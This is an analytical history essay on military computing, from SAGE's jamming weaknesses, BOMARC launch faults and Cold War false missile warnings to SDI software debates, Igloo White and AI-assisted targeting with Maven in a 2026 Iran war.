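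| Conditions | SAGE's tracking |
|---|---|
| No jamming | Practically 100 per cent effective |
| Moderate jamming on single or sweeping frequencies, with chaff | Slightly impaired, largely by the chaff |
| Barrage jamming | Seriously impaired |
| Either kind of jamming, with complicated manoeuvres | Worse still |

The testers did not say how many bombers the system would have missed in each case, and they left out low-level attacks. Their findings still help with a long-running argument among people who had worked on air defence.

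Les Earnest, who helped to integrate fighters and missiles into SAGE between 1956 and 1960, became its best-known critic. In a series of newsgroup posts about military computing that began with *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (Earnest, 1989), he argued that SAGE was designed to work only in peacetime, because jamming would have hidden the bombers' distance and blurred their direction, causing the tracking programs to fail. When he asked a radar specialist during his first week at Lincoln Laboratory what happened if the enemy jammed the radar, the specialist replied, "Well, we shut down."

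Thelen, the Nike veteran, exchanged several angry emails with Earnest and complained that Earnest never gave details. But in *Effectiveness Controversy*, Thelen conceded that Earnest may have had a point. A trained operator looking at a cluttered screen could pick out aircraft by adjusting the set and drawing on experience, and Thelen doubted that automatic equipment could do the same. He admitted that he was guessing at Earnest's reasons and did not know exactly how SAGE's equipment worked.

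Deep River shows that Earnest overstated the case, since SAGE coped fairly well with moderate jamming, but he was right about the heaviest jamming. NORAD expected each heavy Soviet bomber to carry 500 pounds of chaff and 3,000 pounds of jamming equipment. Earnest had also left SAGE by 1960, before the Air Force installed many of the improved radars, and he dismissed the later changes as "Band-aids". NORAD's records suggest that the changes helped, though the Air Force had finished only part of the work by the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

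Wright's account falls between these views. He thought the original long-range radar would have been blind in a real attack and that the newer radars, which used several bands, were a sensible answer. A bomber would often be within range of two or three radars and would need a jammer for each band. But Wright remembered a night exercise near the Canadian border in which the jet stream caught a cloud of chaff. The radars' filters, which removed slow-moving objects, were ineffective against it, and it "very nearly shut us down".

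Wright also criticised how SAGE divided the work. The direction center ran the battle, but the radar stations had the anti-jamming controls and the displays that showed which frequencies were clear. Wright had trained to use this equipment, but the Air Force posted him to a direction center, where the best advice he got was to stay out of the stations' way.

Just before Wright left, staff at his center heard about a plan to use the jamming to find the bombers. A jammed radar cannot measure distance, but it can show the direction of the noise, and lines from two radars cross where the jammer is. With two jammers, each radar has two lines, and they can cross in four places, two of which are empty sky. With 25 jammers, there can be 625 crossings, 600 of them false. Wright thought a program could reject the false ones because they would speed up and slow down in ways that no aircraft could. He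 never learned whether Duluth got the equipment.

### Two faults in the BOMARC launch link

Earnest's posts also describe two faults in the equipment that carried launch commands from SAGE to the BOMARC missiles. The first was in the test system. To check a missile's electronics, staff switched the launch equipment to "test", which blocked the launch, and sent it artificial launch commands. The missile accepted the commands and stayed ready to fire. If someone then switched back to "operate" without resetting each missile separately, every tested missile would rise from its shelter and launch. One of Earnest's colleagues noticed the fault while reviewing the design, and Boeing, which had built the launch equipment, corrected it.

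The second fault came from a safety measure. Two telephone lines ran by different routes from the direction center to each missile site, and if the first failed, a device switched to the second. If both failed, the device stayed connected to the dead second line, amplified its noise and read it as random digits. Earnest's group calculated that this would produce a valid "fire" command after a little over two minutes on average. If the line ran at 1,300 bits a second, as SAGE's radar lines did, the device would read about 156,000 bits in two minutes. A particular string of 17 random bits turns up about once in 131,000 tries, so a command that short would explain the result. A test that cut only the first line would have missed the fault.

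The missile would have risen upright but almost certainly not taken off, because it also needed a full set of guidance commands within a short time. Earnest wrote a report called "Inadvertent erection of the IM-99A" (the missile's official name). Two weeks later, he said, both lines failed at a site in Maryland, near Washington, and a missile stood up, began its launch sequence and stopped. The simple fix was to make the device disconnect when both lines were bad.

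Earnest told these stories about thirty years later, and at least one detail looks wrong. The Air Force had no BOMARC squadron in Maryland, and the nearest one to Washington was at Langley, Virginia, more than 100 miles away. The faults are believable, though, because the Air Force's own survey found in 1962 that a forged track might launch a BOMARC B. In all three cases, the launch equipment acted on data and had no way to check whether it came from a real order.

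### Concrete buildings at bomber bases

SAGE also had to survive long enough to be useful. Earnest recalled that MIT had wanted the direction centers underground and far from cities and military bases, but the Pentagon chose windowless concrete buildings above ground to save money. He also claimed that Air Defense Command then put most of them at SAC bases because these had the best officers' clubs. A Soviet attack on the bombers at those bases would also have destroyed the direction centers there.

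Frank Mertely, one of the officers who planned the network in 1954, rejected this in *Stories about SAGE*. He said the planners' first priority was to keep away from major targets, and that they also looked for good communications and existing buildings. SAC spread its bombers and tankers to some of the chosen bases a few years later, and Mertely agreed with Earnest that the result made SAGE more vulnerable. Mertely is the better witness on how the sites were chosen, because he took part in the planning. Only about six of the 22 American centers were on bases that SAC used heavily in the early 1960s.

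The Air Force tried to move part of the system underground. Its "super combat centers" would have had smaller, transistor computers several hundred feet down. ADC's *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965* puts the cost of the protected network at $2.467 billion up to fiscal year 1964, about an eighth more than the $2.195 billion for the unprotected one. The Air Force approved the plan in February 1959, but the Defense Department soon cut the number of sites from ten to seven. The Air Force cancelled them all in March 1960, after a study critical of the cost.

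Workers had begun digging at only one site, North Bay in Ontario. It opened in 1963 as an ordinary direction center with the old vacuum-tube computers, and it was the only one underground.

Wright thought that in 1962 Soviet bombers would have attacked the radars, direction centers and fighter bases first and then flown on to their other targets. He believed SAGE would have shot down a significant number of the bombers, and probably some American fighters too, but would only have "blunted the blows".

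### Fewer centers for more money

In December 1955 the Air Force planned 46 direction centers at a total cost of $1.161 billion. Volmar follows the number down to 32 in 1956 and 28 in 1957, each time with eight combat centers, the headquarters that supervised groups of sectors. In the end the Air Force built 22 in the United States, and the one at North Bay made 23. (Volmar gives a total of 22 that includes the Canadian center, but the closures he lists add up to 23.)

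By the time North Bay opened, the Air Force had shut five of the other SAGE centres, none of which had run for more than four years. It closed four more in 1966 and 1967 and eight in 1968 and 1969. The last six shut in 1983. The centres closed mainly because the Soviet Union had invested in missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

Estimates of what all this cost range from about $1 billion to $12 billion, partly because they cover different things:

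| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.161 billion | The 1955 plan for 46 direction centers |
| $2.195 billion | The unprotected network up to fiscal year 1964, as estimated around 1959 |
| $2 billion a year | The programme in 1962, according to Volmar |
| $11 billion | The whole project, according to Volmar |
| $4 billion to $12 billion | The whole system in dollars of about 1960, according to Edwards |

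The second and third figures cannot both describe the same spending, since a single year at the higher rate would have used up nearly the whole budget to 1964. The annual figure probably includes radars, communications, staff or weapons that the planners counted elsewhere. The totals of $4 billion and more must also include much more than the centers. Edwards said IBM received about $500 million for its 56 computers, or roughly $9 million each, so the computers were a small part of any larger total. The centers seem to have cost a little over $2 billion, and the system around them several times as much. Even counting only the centers, the Air Force paid nearly twice the 1955 price for half as many.

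### Was it a success anyway?

Historians mostly agree that SAGE was a poor defence, but some call it a success for other reasons. Volmar reviews the main arguments. In *The Closed World* (1996), Edwards concludes that SAGE "would not have worked" in a war, but that it did work as industrial policy, by paying for a new computer industry, and as ideology, by giving people the impression of an active defence and easing some of their fear of nuclear war. The claim about ideology is harder to check, because testing it would require evidence of what the public knew and felt.

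In *Rescuing Prometheus*, the historian of technology Thomas Hughes treated SAGE as a place where engineers and managers learned to build very large systems. He compared it with the Erie Canal, where many American engineers trained in the early nineteenth century. People who had worked on SAGE took the methods they learned there into airline reservations and civil air traffic control. According to an estimate Edwards gave in 1998, SAGE employed about a fifth of the world's programmers at its peak.

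In *From Whirlwind to MITRE* (2000), the standard history of the computer's development, Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith present the project as an engineering success and credit it with advances in computer memory, displays, networking and real-time computing. The MITRE Corporation, which MIT had created to continue the work on SAGE, originally commissioned their account. Redmond had also co-written a secret Air Force history that documented the project's management troubles in detail.

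Volmar objects that all these benefits were claimed only afterwards. The Air Force did not pay for SAGE to train programmers or start a software industry, and nobody in 1950 or 1955 could have promised those results. In his view, the engineers who had staked their careers on the project told this story about themselves, and historians then repeated it. They avoided asking whether the computer did its job at a reasonable cost.

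The objection is a good one, but the benefits were real. Airlines and air traffic controllers used what SAGE's engineers had learned, whether or not anyone had planned it. The claims still don't justify the spending, because they leave out what else the money could have done. The US Navy and Canada built their own real-time computers for air defence in the 1950s, so some of these advances would probably have come without SAGE. The government could also have trained programmers and paid for research on computer memory without building 23 direction centers.

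Volmar adds that the Air Force never said what would count as success. Earnest likewise complained in 1998 that SAGE had no requirement to defeat a bomber attack of any particular size. The 1952 estimate of 60 to 70 per cent was a hope that nobody wrote into a contract. An exercise like Sky Shield could therefore produce a terrible score without showing that any contractor had failed to meet its contract.

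### Did SAGE deter an attack?

SAGE may still have been useful if it discouraged the Soviet Union from attacking, which even Earnest allowed was possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense* lists the ability to defend against bombers among President Kennedy's military advantages during the Cuban missile crisis.

A defence that shoots down a quarter of the bombers might protect more than a quarter of the targets, because the attacker has to plan for the losses. Each bomber would have a 75 per cent chance of reaching its target. A planner who wanted to be at least 90 per cent sure of hitting any given target would have to send two bombers, which raises the chance that at least one arrives to 94 per cent. A force of 200 bombers could then attack 100 targets instead of 200. This assumes that the losses are independent and that each bomber attacks one place.

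Deterrence also depended on what Soviet planners believed. NORAD had kept the Sky Shield results secret, so the planners may have overestimated SAGE. In that case, SAGE could have deterred them even if it would have failed in a war.

The absence of a Soviet attack does not show whether SAGE prevented one, because the United States could have destroyed Soviet cities in return, and that threat would explain Soviet caution with or without SAGE. The Soviet decision to build missiles instead of a large bomber fleet is not clear evidence either, since Volmar attributes it to the cost of long-range bombers and the lack of bases near North America. Soviet war plans from the period could show whether SAGE affected Soviet decisions, for example if planners assigned extra bombers to each target or dropped some targets because of American air defences. Even that would not prove that they would have attacked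 without SAGE.

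## What changed when the threat became missiles?

A Soviet bomber would have taken hours to reach an American city, so a controller who doubted a track had time to send a fighter to look at it. No fighter could catch a ballistic missile, which would arrive in about half an hour, and for most of the Cold War the United States had no working defence against one. Officers who had once steered fighters towards a target now had to decide whether to believe a computer's report that missiles were coming.

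### Fifteen minutes of warning

After Sputnik, the US Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radar sites at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, each search radar had a fixed antenna 400 feet wide that swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer would use the missile's position and speed to calculate its path and predict where it would land, to within about 300 miles. The flight from the Soviet Union would take 33 to 46 minutes, and the radars would give at least 15 minutes' warning.

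That was just enough time to save the bombers. According to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, SAC could launch its whole alert force in as little as 11 minutes, which left about four minutes to decide. A commander could send up bombers on a doubtful warning because, unlike missiles, they could be called back. From 1971, satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines extended the warning to perhaps 27 minutes, though a missile from a submarine near the coast might allow only three to seven. Wainstein and colleagues describe how warning, which had mainly served to launch and direct the defences, became more valuable for the time it gave leaders to choose a response.

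Automatic alarms already had a poor record. In a 1958 test of the Distant Early Warning Line, the main radars detected all 73 flights by Strategic Air Command aircraft, but they also raised about 9,750 alarms, of which only 14 per cent were genuine. The smaller radars raised as many as four false alarms a minute, and their operators lost confidence in them. The proportion of genuine alarms was bound to be lower for missiles, because a genuine alarm might never come.

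### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, days after Thule began limited operation, its radar picked up the rising moon and its equipment sent a level-five alarm, then the highest, to NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while one from a missile at the limit of the radar's range takes three hundredths of a second. A radar that times each echo from its latest pulse would make the moon appear much closer than it is.

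Ray reports that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had predicted no impact points. The object also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower fan to the upper one, a gap that a missile would have crossed in a couple of minutes. This was better evidence, but it arrived after the minimum warning time would have run out. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that week, which made a surprise attack less likely.

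Popular accounts are more dramatic than Ray's. David Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) says the radar signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent. Ray mentions no panic and does not say how long the decision took, though an official historian had little reason to dwell on panic. The 99.9 per cent figure may be what level five was supposed to mean rather than what anybody at NORAD believed.

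Thule also lacked the tracking radars that the Air Force had planned to reduce false alarms. Budget limits delayed them, and builders did not finish the only one approved for the site until July 1961. After engineers stopped the computer from receiving echoes from the moon, test equipment and vehicles near the antennas set off alarms, and later satellites and their fragments did too.

### Exercise data, 1979

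On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command center showed a mass Soviet missile attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes this to test data that somebody had mistakenly fed into the live warning computers. The display therefore showed what a real attack was supposed to look like, and officers could not reject it as absurd. But they could check the satellites and radars, which showed no launches.

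Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the scare lasted six minutes. National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), which draws on declassified papers, reports that NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. It also reports that ten fighters still took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

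The archive also reprints a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later the secretary of defense. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide called a third time and said that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, connects it with the exercise data. But the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit the alarm of June 1980 at least as well, so the story may be about that alarm instead.

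Before the false alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. Afterward, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility. NORAD's commander admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

### A chip that wrote twos, 1980

The best-documented case began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes what happened. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's bomber crews started their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles launched from submarines.

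NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a blank attack message, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what their own equipment was sending.

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two clues existed only because the chip failed at random. If it had sent every post the same steady figure, the officers would have had only the satellites and radars to check it against.

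Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it sent out another false attack warning. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then replaced the blank attack messages with ordinary test messages and gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

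### Five missiles, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet command post south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. A new satellite system had supplied the data, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell headquarters whether the warning was real. Relations with Washington were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 less than four weeks earlier.

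Petrov had less to check against than the Americans had in 1980. Ground radars showed nothing, but any missiles would have stayed below their horizon for several more minutes. By his own later account, he reported a false alarm about five minutes after the first warning. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that the authorities had rushed into service. He could not be sure until the missiles' expected arrival time had passed. Investigators concluded that the satellite had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

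Petrov later described his decision as a fifty-fifty guess. He also said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to follow orders, and that he had a civilian education and did not normally work that shift. His reasoning would have failed against an accidental launch of a few missiles, or a small strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership.

### Did people prove a reliable check?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 the electronics had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated it", and that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. Bowsher, who headed GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions are defensible. SAC prepared its bombers and started their engines on a false report, but an attack would have required many further decisions.

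Officers caught the errors in 1979 and 1980 mainly because they had other machines to check against. They could compare NORAD's computers with satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect the missile itself, and a single fault was unlikely to cause a false warning in all three. Their comparison was useful, but they could not have made it with only one sensor and one screen. In 1960 and 1983, officers had to judge whether the report made sense as an attack, which is a weaker test.

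The number of alarms also makes the officers' disbelief look more skilful than it was. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, or about 98 a year. Even if a real attack came once a century, an officer who dismissed every detection without looking would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The record shows that officers did not mistake false alarms for attacks, but not whether they would have recognised a real attack in time, because there was none. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of bad data.

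Four correct decisions in four famous cases also prove little. If officers had a 50 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, they would still get all four right one time in sixteen. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same errors could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also thought blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking why they had designed a system in which one fault could cause a false warning. Five years after the chip failed, Bowsher reported that false events had "not stopped", and that NORAD and the other command centers could still reach different assessments from the same data.

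American officials relied on what Defense Secretary Harold Brown called "human safeguards". The Soviet Union, which feared that a first strike would kill its leaders, developed a system in the 1980s called Perimeter that involved fewer people in the decision to launch. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Waiting for explosions protected Perimeter against a false report of missiles in flight, but the system left the final decision to very junior officers.

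### Nike-X and Safeguard

Officers had a few minutes to think when a false warning came in, but a defence that shot missiles down would leave them only seconds. In the 1960s the US Army developed Nike-X, which Time's *The ABM* describes as combining two types of missile with radars that could handle many targets at once. The radars steered their beams electronically, without moving an antenna. Spartan, a long-range missile, would attack warheads in space, and Sprint would intercept those that got through. Both missiles carried nuclear warheads.

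In space, light decoys travel at the same speed as a warhead, but the atmosphere slows them. Waiting for this to happen let the defence tell them apart more easily, but it left Sprint very little time. A warhead coming in at a shallow angle travels about 150 miles as it descends the last 60, which takes less than 40 seconds at four miles a second. In that time the defence had to sort warheads from decoys, choose an interceptor and fly it to the meeting point. An officer who took ten seconds to approve each shot could have approved at most three.

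In March 1969 President Nixon's administration turned the programme into Safeguard, which would protect missile silos instead of cities. *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System*, an overview from the system's developers, explains that the computers controlled both the radars and the interceptors. Once the commander had permission to fight, the software tracked the warheads, assigned interceptors (the problem that Callero's program addressed) and launched them. The commander decided, for the battle as a whole, whether to release the nuclear warheads, which prepared plan the computers should follow, and whether to hold fire. This was a much smaller role than that of a SAGE weapons director, who chose the fighters for a particular bomber.

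According to *SAFEGUARD System*, a history of the project, the Army planned up to twelve sites but built one, in North Dakota, with a command center in Colorado. The site became fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to close it, and it never faced an attack.

### The software argument of 1969

Most scientists who opposed the missile defence were physicists, and they argued mainly about decoys, radar blackout from nuclear explosions and the arms race. Some computer specialists objected for a different reason. J. C. R. Licklider, who had hoped in 1960 for a close partnership between people and computers, argued in a chapter of Abram Chayes and Jerome Wiesner's 1969 book against Safeguard that large programs regularly cost more and took longer than their builders expected, and that users got the errors out only by running them for a long time in real conditions.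 A missile defence would have no such period of use. The programmer Daniel McCracken organised other computer specialists into a group called Computer Professionals Against the ABM.

Experience with earlier air defence systems supports Licklider's argument. Only a flight with a real pilot revealed that SAGE's steering program ignored the aircraft's turning radius, and only trials at sea revealed the instruction that set a naval computer's clock to zero. Programmers then corrected both errors. The Army could fire interceptors at single test warheads over the Pacific, but it could not stage a raid of hundreds of warheads amid nuclear explosions.

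Safeguard's supporters reasonably answered that imperfect software could still be worth having to defend missile silos. A defence of cities fails badly if one warhead gets through, but a defence of silos succeeds if enough missiles survive to retaliate. This answer doesn't cover an error that stops the whole system at once, as the naval clock fault did.

In *Arguments that Count*, the historian Rebecca Slayton argues that physicists' warnings carried much more weight than those of computer specialists because physicists could calculate from accepted laws, whereas computing in 1969 was a young field without an agreed way to show that a program was too complex to trust. On her account, Licklider's argument was sound but had little influence because his profession could not yet back it with established principles. Politics must have mattered too, since the physicists' arguments about decoys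 and blackout did not stop Safeguard in 1969 either.

### Parnas and "Star Wars"

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began research on it. *Star Wars*, an essay on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, quotes a 1985 estimate that the system would need up to 100 million lines of error-free code. Even with only one error in every 10,000 lines, 100 million lines would contain 10,000 errors.

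David Parnas, a leading software engineer, sat on the panel that SDI's managers had asked to identify the computing problems. When he resigned in 1985, he submitted eight short papers. He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, no matter how much SDI spent on it.

He argued that programmers could not specify how to recognise targets and decoys that an enemy had yet to design, or predict how much work the computers would face at any moment. A battle would also be over before anybody could correct a mistake. He also argued that engineers could not test software the way they test a bridge. If a bridge holds ten tons and twenty tons, they can assume that it holds fifteen, because small changes in load have small effects. In software, one changed digit can send a program down a path that nobody has tried. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no branches has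 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁰. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years.

The other panel members answered that the difficulty depended on the design. They proposed many battle stations that would work almost independently, so that engineers could test one and draw conclusions about the rest. This would have reduced the complexity, but stations that do not share data on decoys and targets waste shots. Identical stations also have the same errors. Suppose 10,000 warheads are launched against three layers of defence, each designed to stop 90 per cent. If the layers fail independently, ten warheads get through, but an error common to all three could let through thousands.

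Parnas's critics could point to the Space Shuttle's control program as evidence that careful work can produce trustworthy software. It was advanced for its time and had extraordinarily few errors in flight (Leveson, 2020). Unlike a missile defence system, though, the shuttle flew repeatedly and faced no opponent trying to confuse its computers.

Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, disputes the claim that a missile defence would need unattainably perfect software. Telephone networks and banks run every day on programs with known errors. Even an imperfect defence might discourage an attacker who could not be sure it would fail. This is the best reply to Parnas, but it changes the goal of the defence. Reagan had promised to replace the threat of retaliation, and a government that cannot trust its defence has to keep that threat.

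Parnas had more effect than Licklider. According to Physics World's review of Slayton's book, software arguments began to register with the Reagan administration only after Parnas resigned in 1985. Cimbala (2014), also reviewing the book, notes that the Defense Department's first studies of SDI had already found software to be the main computing problem. Parnas therefore told officials little that their advisers had not, but his resignation made the problem public.

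Slayton's *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, extends the argument. Software has to fit the procedures of many organisations and machines, and because those procedures follow no natural law, engineers find many software errors only in use. In 2007 the navigation computers of six F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan failed when the planes crossed the International Date Line. The fighters followed their refuelling tankers home, and programmers fixed the error within 48 hours, which is longer than they would have during a missile attack.

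The United States began to deploy a smaller national defence in 2004, meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. By October 2013 the system had hit 8 of 16 test targets. Crews in American missile defence tests knew to within several hours when to expect the target.

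## How did these methods reach the choice of targets on the ground?

SAGE joined radars, telephone lines, a computer and officers at screens into one system for stopping bombers. Over the following decades the US armed forces used the same arrangement for other purposes, and in 2026 software proposed targets for American air strikes on Iran. People and documents connect some steps in this history, but for others the only evidence of a link is that the systems are similar.

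### Command systems modelled on SAGE

In the late 1950s the US Air Force started nearly two dozen computerised command systems, and Volmar traces most of them back to SAGE in one way or another. A SAGE computer received new radar measurements every few seconds, so the next report soon exposed a wrong position. A headquarters computer instead held what people had typed in about crews, bases and fuel, and a wrong entry could stay there until somebody noticed it. Strategic Air Command wanted its system, 465L, to carry orders to bomber and missile units and to show which of them were ready. 465L took about a decade to come fully into service.

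Volmar's main criticism is that each command ordered a system that suited its own needs, but together the systems "failed to cohere" against the much greater danger of a nuclear war. In 1985, Bowsher complained that NORAD and other command centers could reach different assessments from the same data, which suggests that the problem lasted.

SAGE was easier to copy when the task was still air defense. In 1962 the Air Force planned hand-operated posts at some radar sites, which would take over if Soviet missiles destroyed the local direction center. It later gave these posts transistor computers. By 1972 it judged that twelve of them and the six remaining SAGE centers were enough to direct its much smaller force of interceptors.

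### Igloo White

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took up a plan to watch such routes with electronic sensors. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, name four academics who had urged McNamara to have scientists study the problem. Two of them, Jerome Wiesner and Jerrold Zacharias, had been involved in SAGE's beginnings.

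The sensor network, Operation Igloo White, ran from 1967 to 1972. *From Keyhole to Big Brother* (MacWillie, 2018) describes how aircraft dropped more than 20,000 sensors along the trail to pick up sound, heat, vibration or traces of urine. When a sensor detected something, it sent a short radio alert to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed it to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. A team there sorted the alerts and directed air strikes. MacWillie writes that the Air Force modelled this building on a SAGE center.

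A single alert showed only that something had passed a sensor, but a series of alerts along the same road gave a direction and a speed. Suppose a truck sets off two sensors half a mile apart, the second three minutes after the first. It is moving at 10 mph, so five minutes later it should be 0.83 miles past the second sensor. If the driver sped up to 12 mph at the second sensor, the prediction is nearly 300 yards short. If the driver pulled over under the trees there, the prediction is 0.83 miles too far.

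Edwards writes in *The Closed World* that Igloo White usually took no more than five minutes to go from alert to bombs. The center radioed coordinates to a patrolling jet, whose navigation computer steered it to the right square of the map. The center's computers could also release the bombs, and in most cases no American saw the target.

Edwards puts the official claim at 35,000 trucks destroyed, at a cost of nearly $1 billion a year. That would be about $140,000 per truck even if every claim were true. But a 1971 Senate staff report noted that the Air Force had claimed more trucks in a year than the US embassy believed North Vietnam had. The comparison is imperfect because North Vietnam kept importing trucks, but it still suggests heavy overcounting. So does the shortage of wrecks, which reconnaissance crews jokingly blamed on a "great Laotian truck eater" that came out at night.

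No reliable total of destroyed trucks exists, because bombs fell at night under a forest canopy and a flash or a fire could pass for a burning truck. Edwards adds that the North Vietnamese set off the sensors with bags of urine and recordings of truck engines. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) judge the project "at best, mildly successful" and easy to fool. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam still supplied a large invasion of the South with tanks.

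In a speech in October 1969, General William Westmoreland predicted that computers and data links would let an army find, follow and target enemy forces almost instantly. Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam and was then the Army's chief of staff, expected an automated battlefield within ten years.

He was much too early. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde report that precision munitions made up only 8 per cent of those the United States used in the Gulf War of 1991, rising to 68 per cent in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. More accurate weapons also did not help anyone decide where to aim them. In 2003 precision strikes meant to kill senior Iraqi leaders missed them and killed more than 100 civilians.

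### Why the ground is harder

Air defence computers were designed on the assumption that a target would keep moving much as it had been. A truck is in one respect easier to predict than a bomber, since it usually stays on a road, but unlike a bomber it can stop or park under a tree, which breaks that assumption.

Identification is also harder on the ground. A SAGE crew had reason to look closer at an aircraft that had no flight plan and gave no IFF reply. Civilians on the ground don't file travel plans, and their cars carry no IFF, so a missing record is almost no help in identifying a vehicle or a house. Fighters also live among civilians, use the same roads and telephones, and may try to pass as civilians.

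The result of an attack on a ground target is often unclear as well. A destroyed bomber disappears from radar, but a truck that stopped setting off sensors might have been destroyed, parked or on a different road. If an air force counts every such truck as destroyed, its records will show success whatever happens on the ground, and nobody will have a reason to change the method.

Outdated information had hardly been a problem in air defence, but it became one with ground targets. SAGE's program soon marked a poorly followed track as lost. But a building does not move, so its entry in a target list can keep the right coordinates for decades while the people using the building change.

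### Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven to train software to recognise objects in drone video. To train such a program, people label thousands of images, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the current product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, as a single program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets, and helps staff compare the munitions and fuel needed to attack them. It therefore brings together several of the tasks that air defence systems performed, including weapon assignment.

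*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System by September 2026. American forces used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that with AI, work that once took hours or days took seconds.

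Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets, but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A program that points out places to examine takes part in the choice of targets, even if it never adds one to the list.

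It is also unclear how many of the targets Maven found. Albergotti's sources said the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. For fixed sites, the military had lists that analysts had compiled over many years, so the software may have sped up planning for many strikes without finding their targets.

Cooper said the campaign had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months after the war began, and that by July Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The number of targets struck can't show whether the campaign succeeded, just as truck counts couldn't in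 Laos.

How much checking happens depends on staffing and orders as well as on the speed of the software. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but several people can check targets at once. Ten minutes of checking for each strike would take about 167 hours of work, which seven people on duty at all times could do. An hour for each would take 42 people, which an army can find, and it can check fixed targets long before a war. The Pentagon had fewer people for this work in 2026 because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made deep cuts to its programme for reducing civilian harm. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the commanders he consulted had all wanted to keep it.

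### Israel's target-generation systems

Israel had used such software for years before the Iran war. The Washington Institute names two systems that combine intelligence and recommend targets, Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people.

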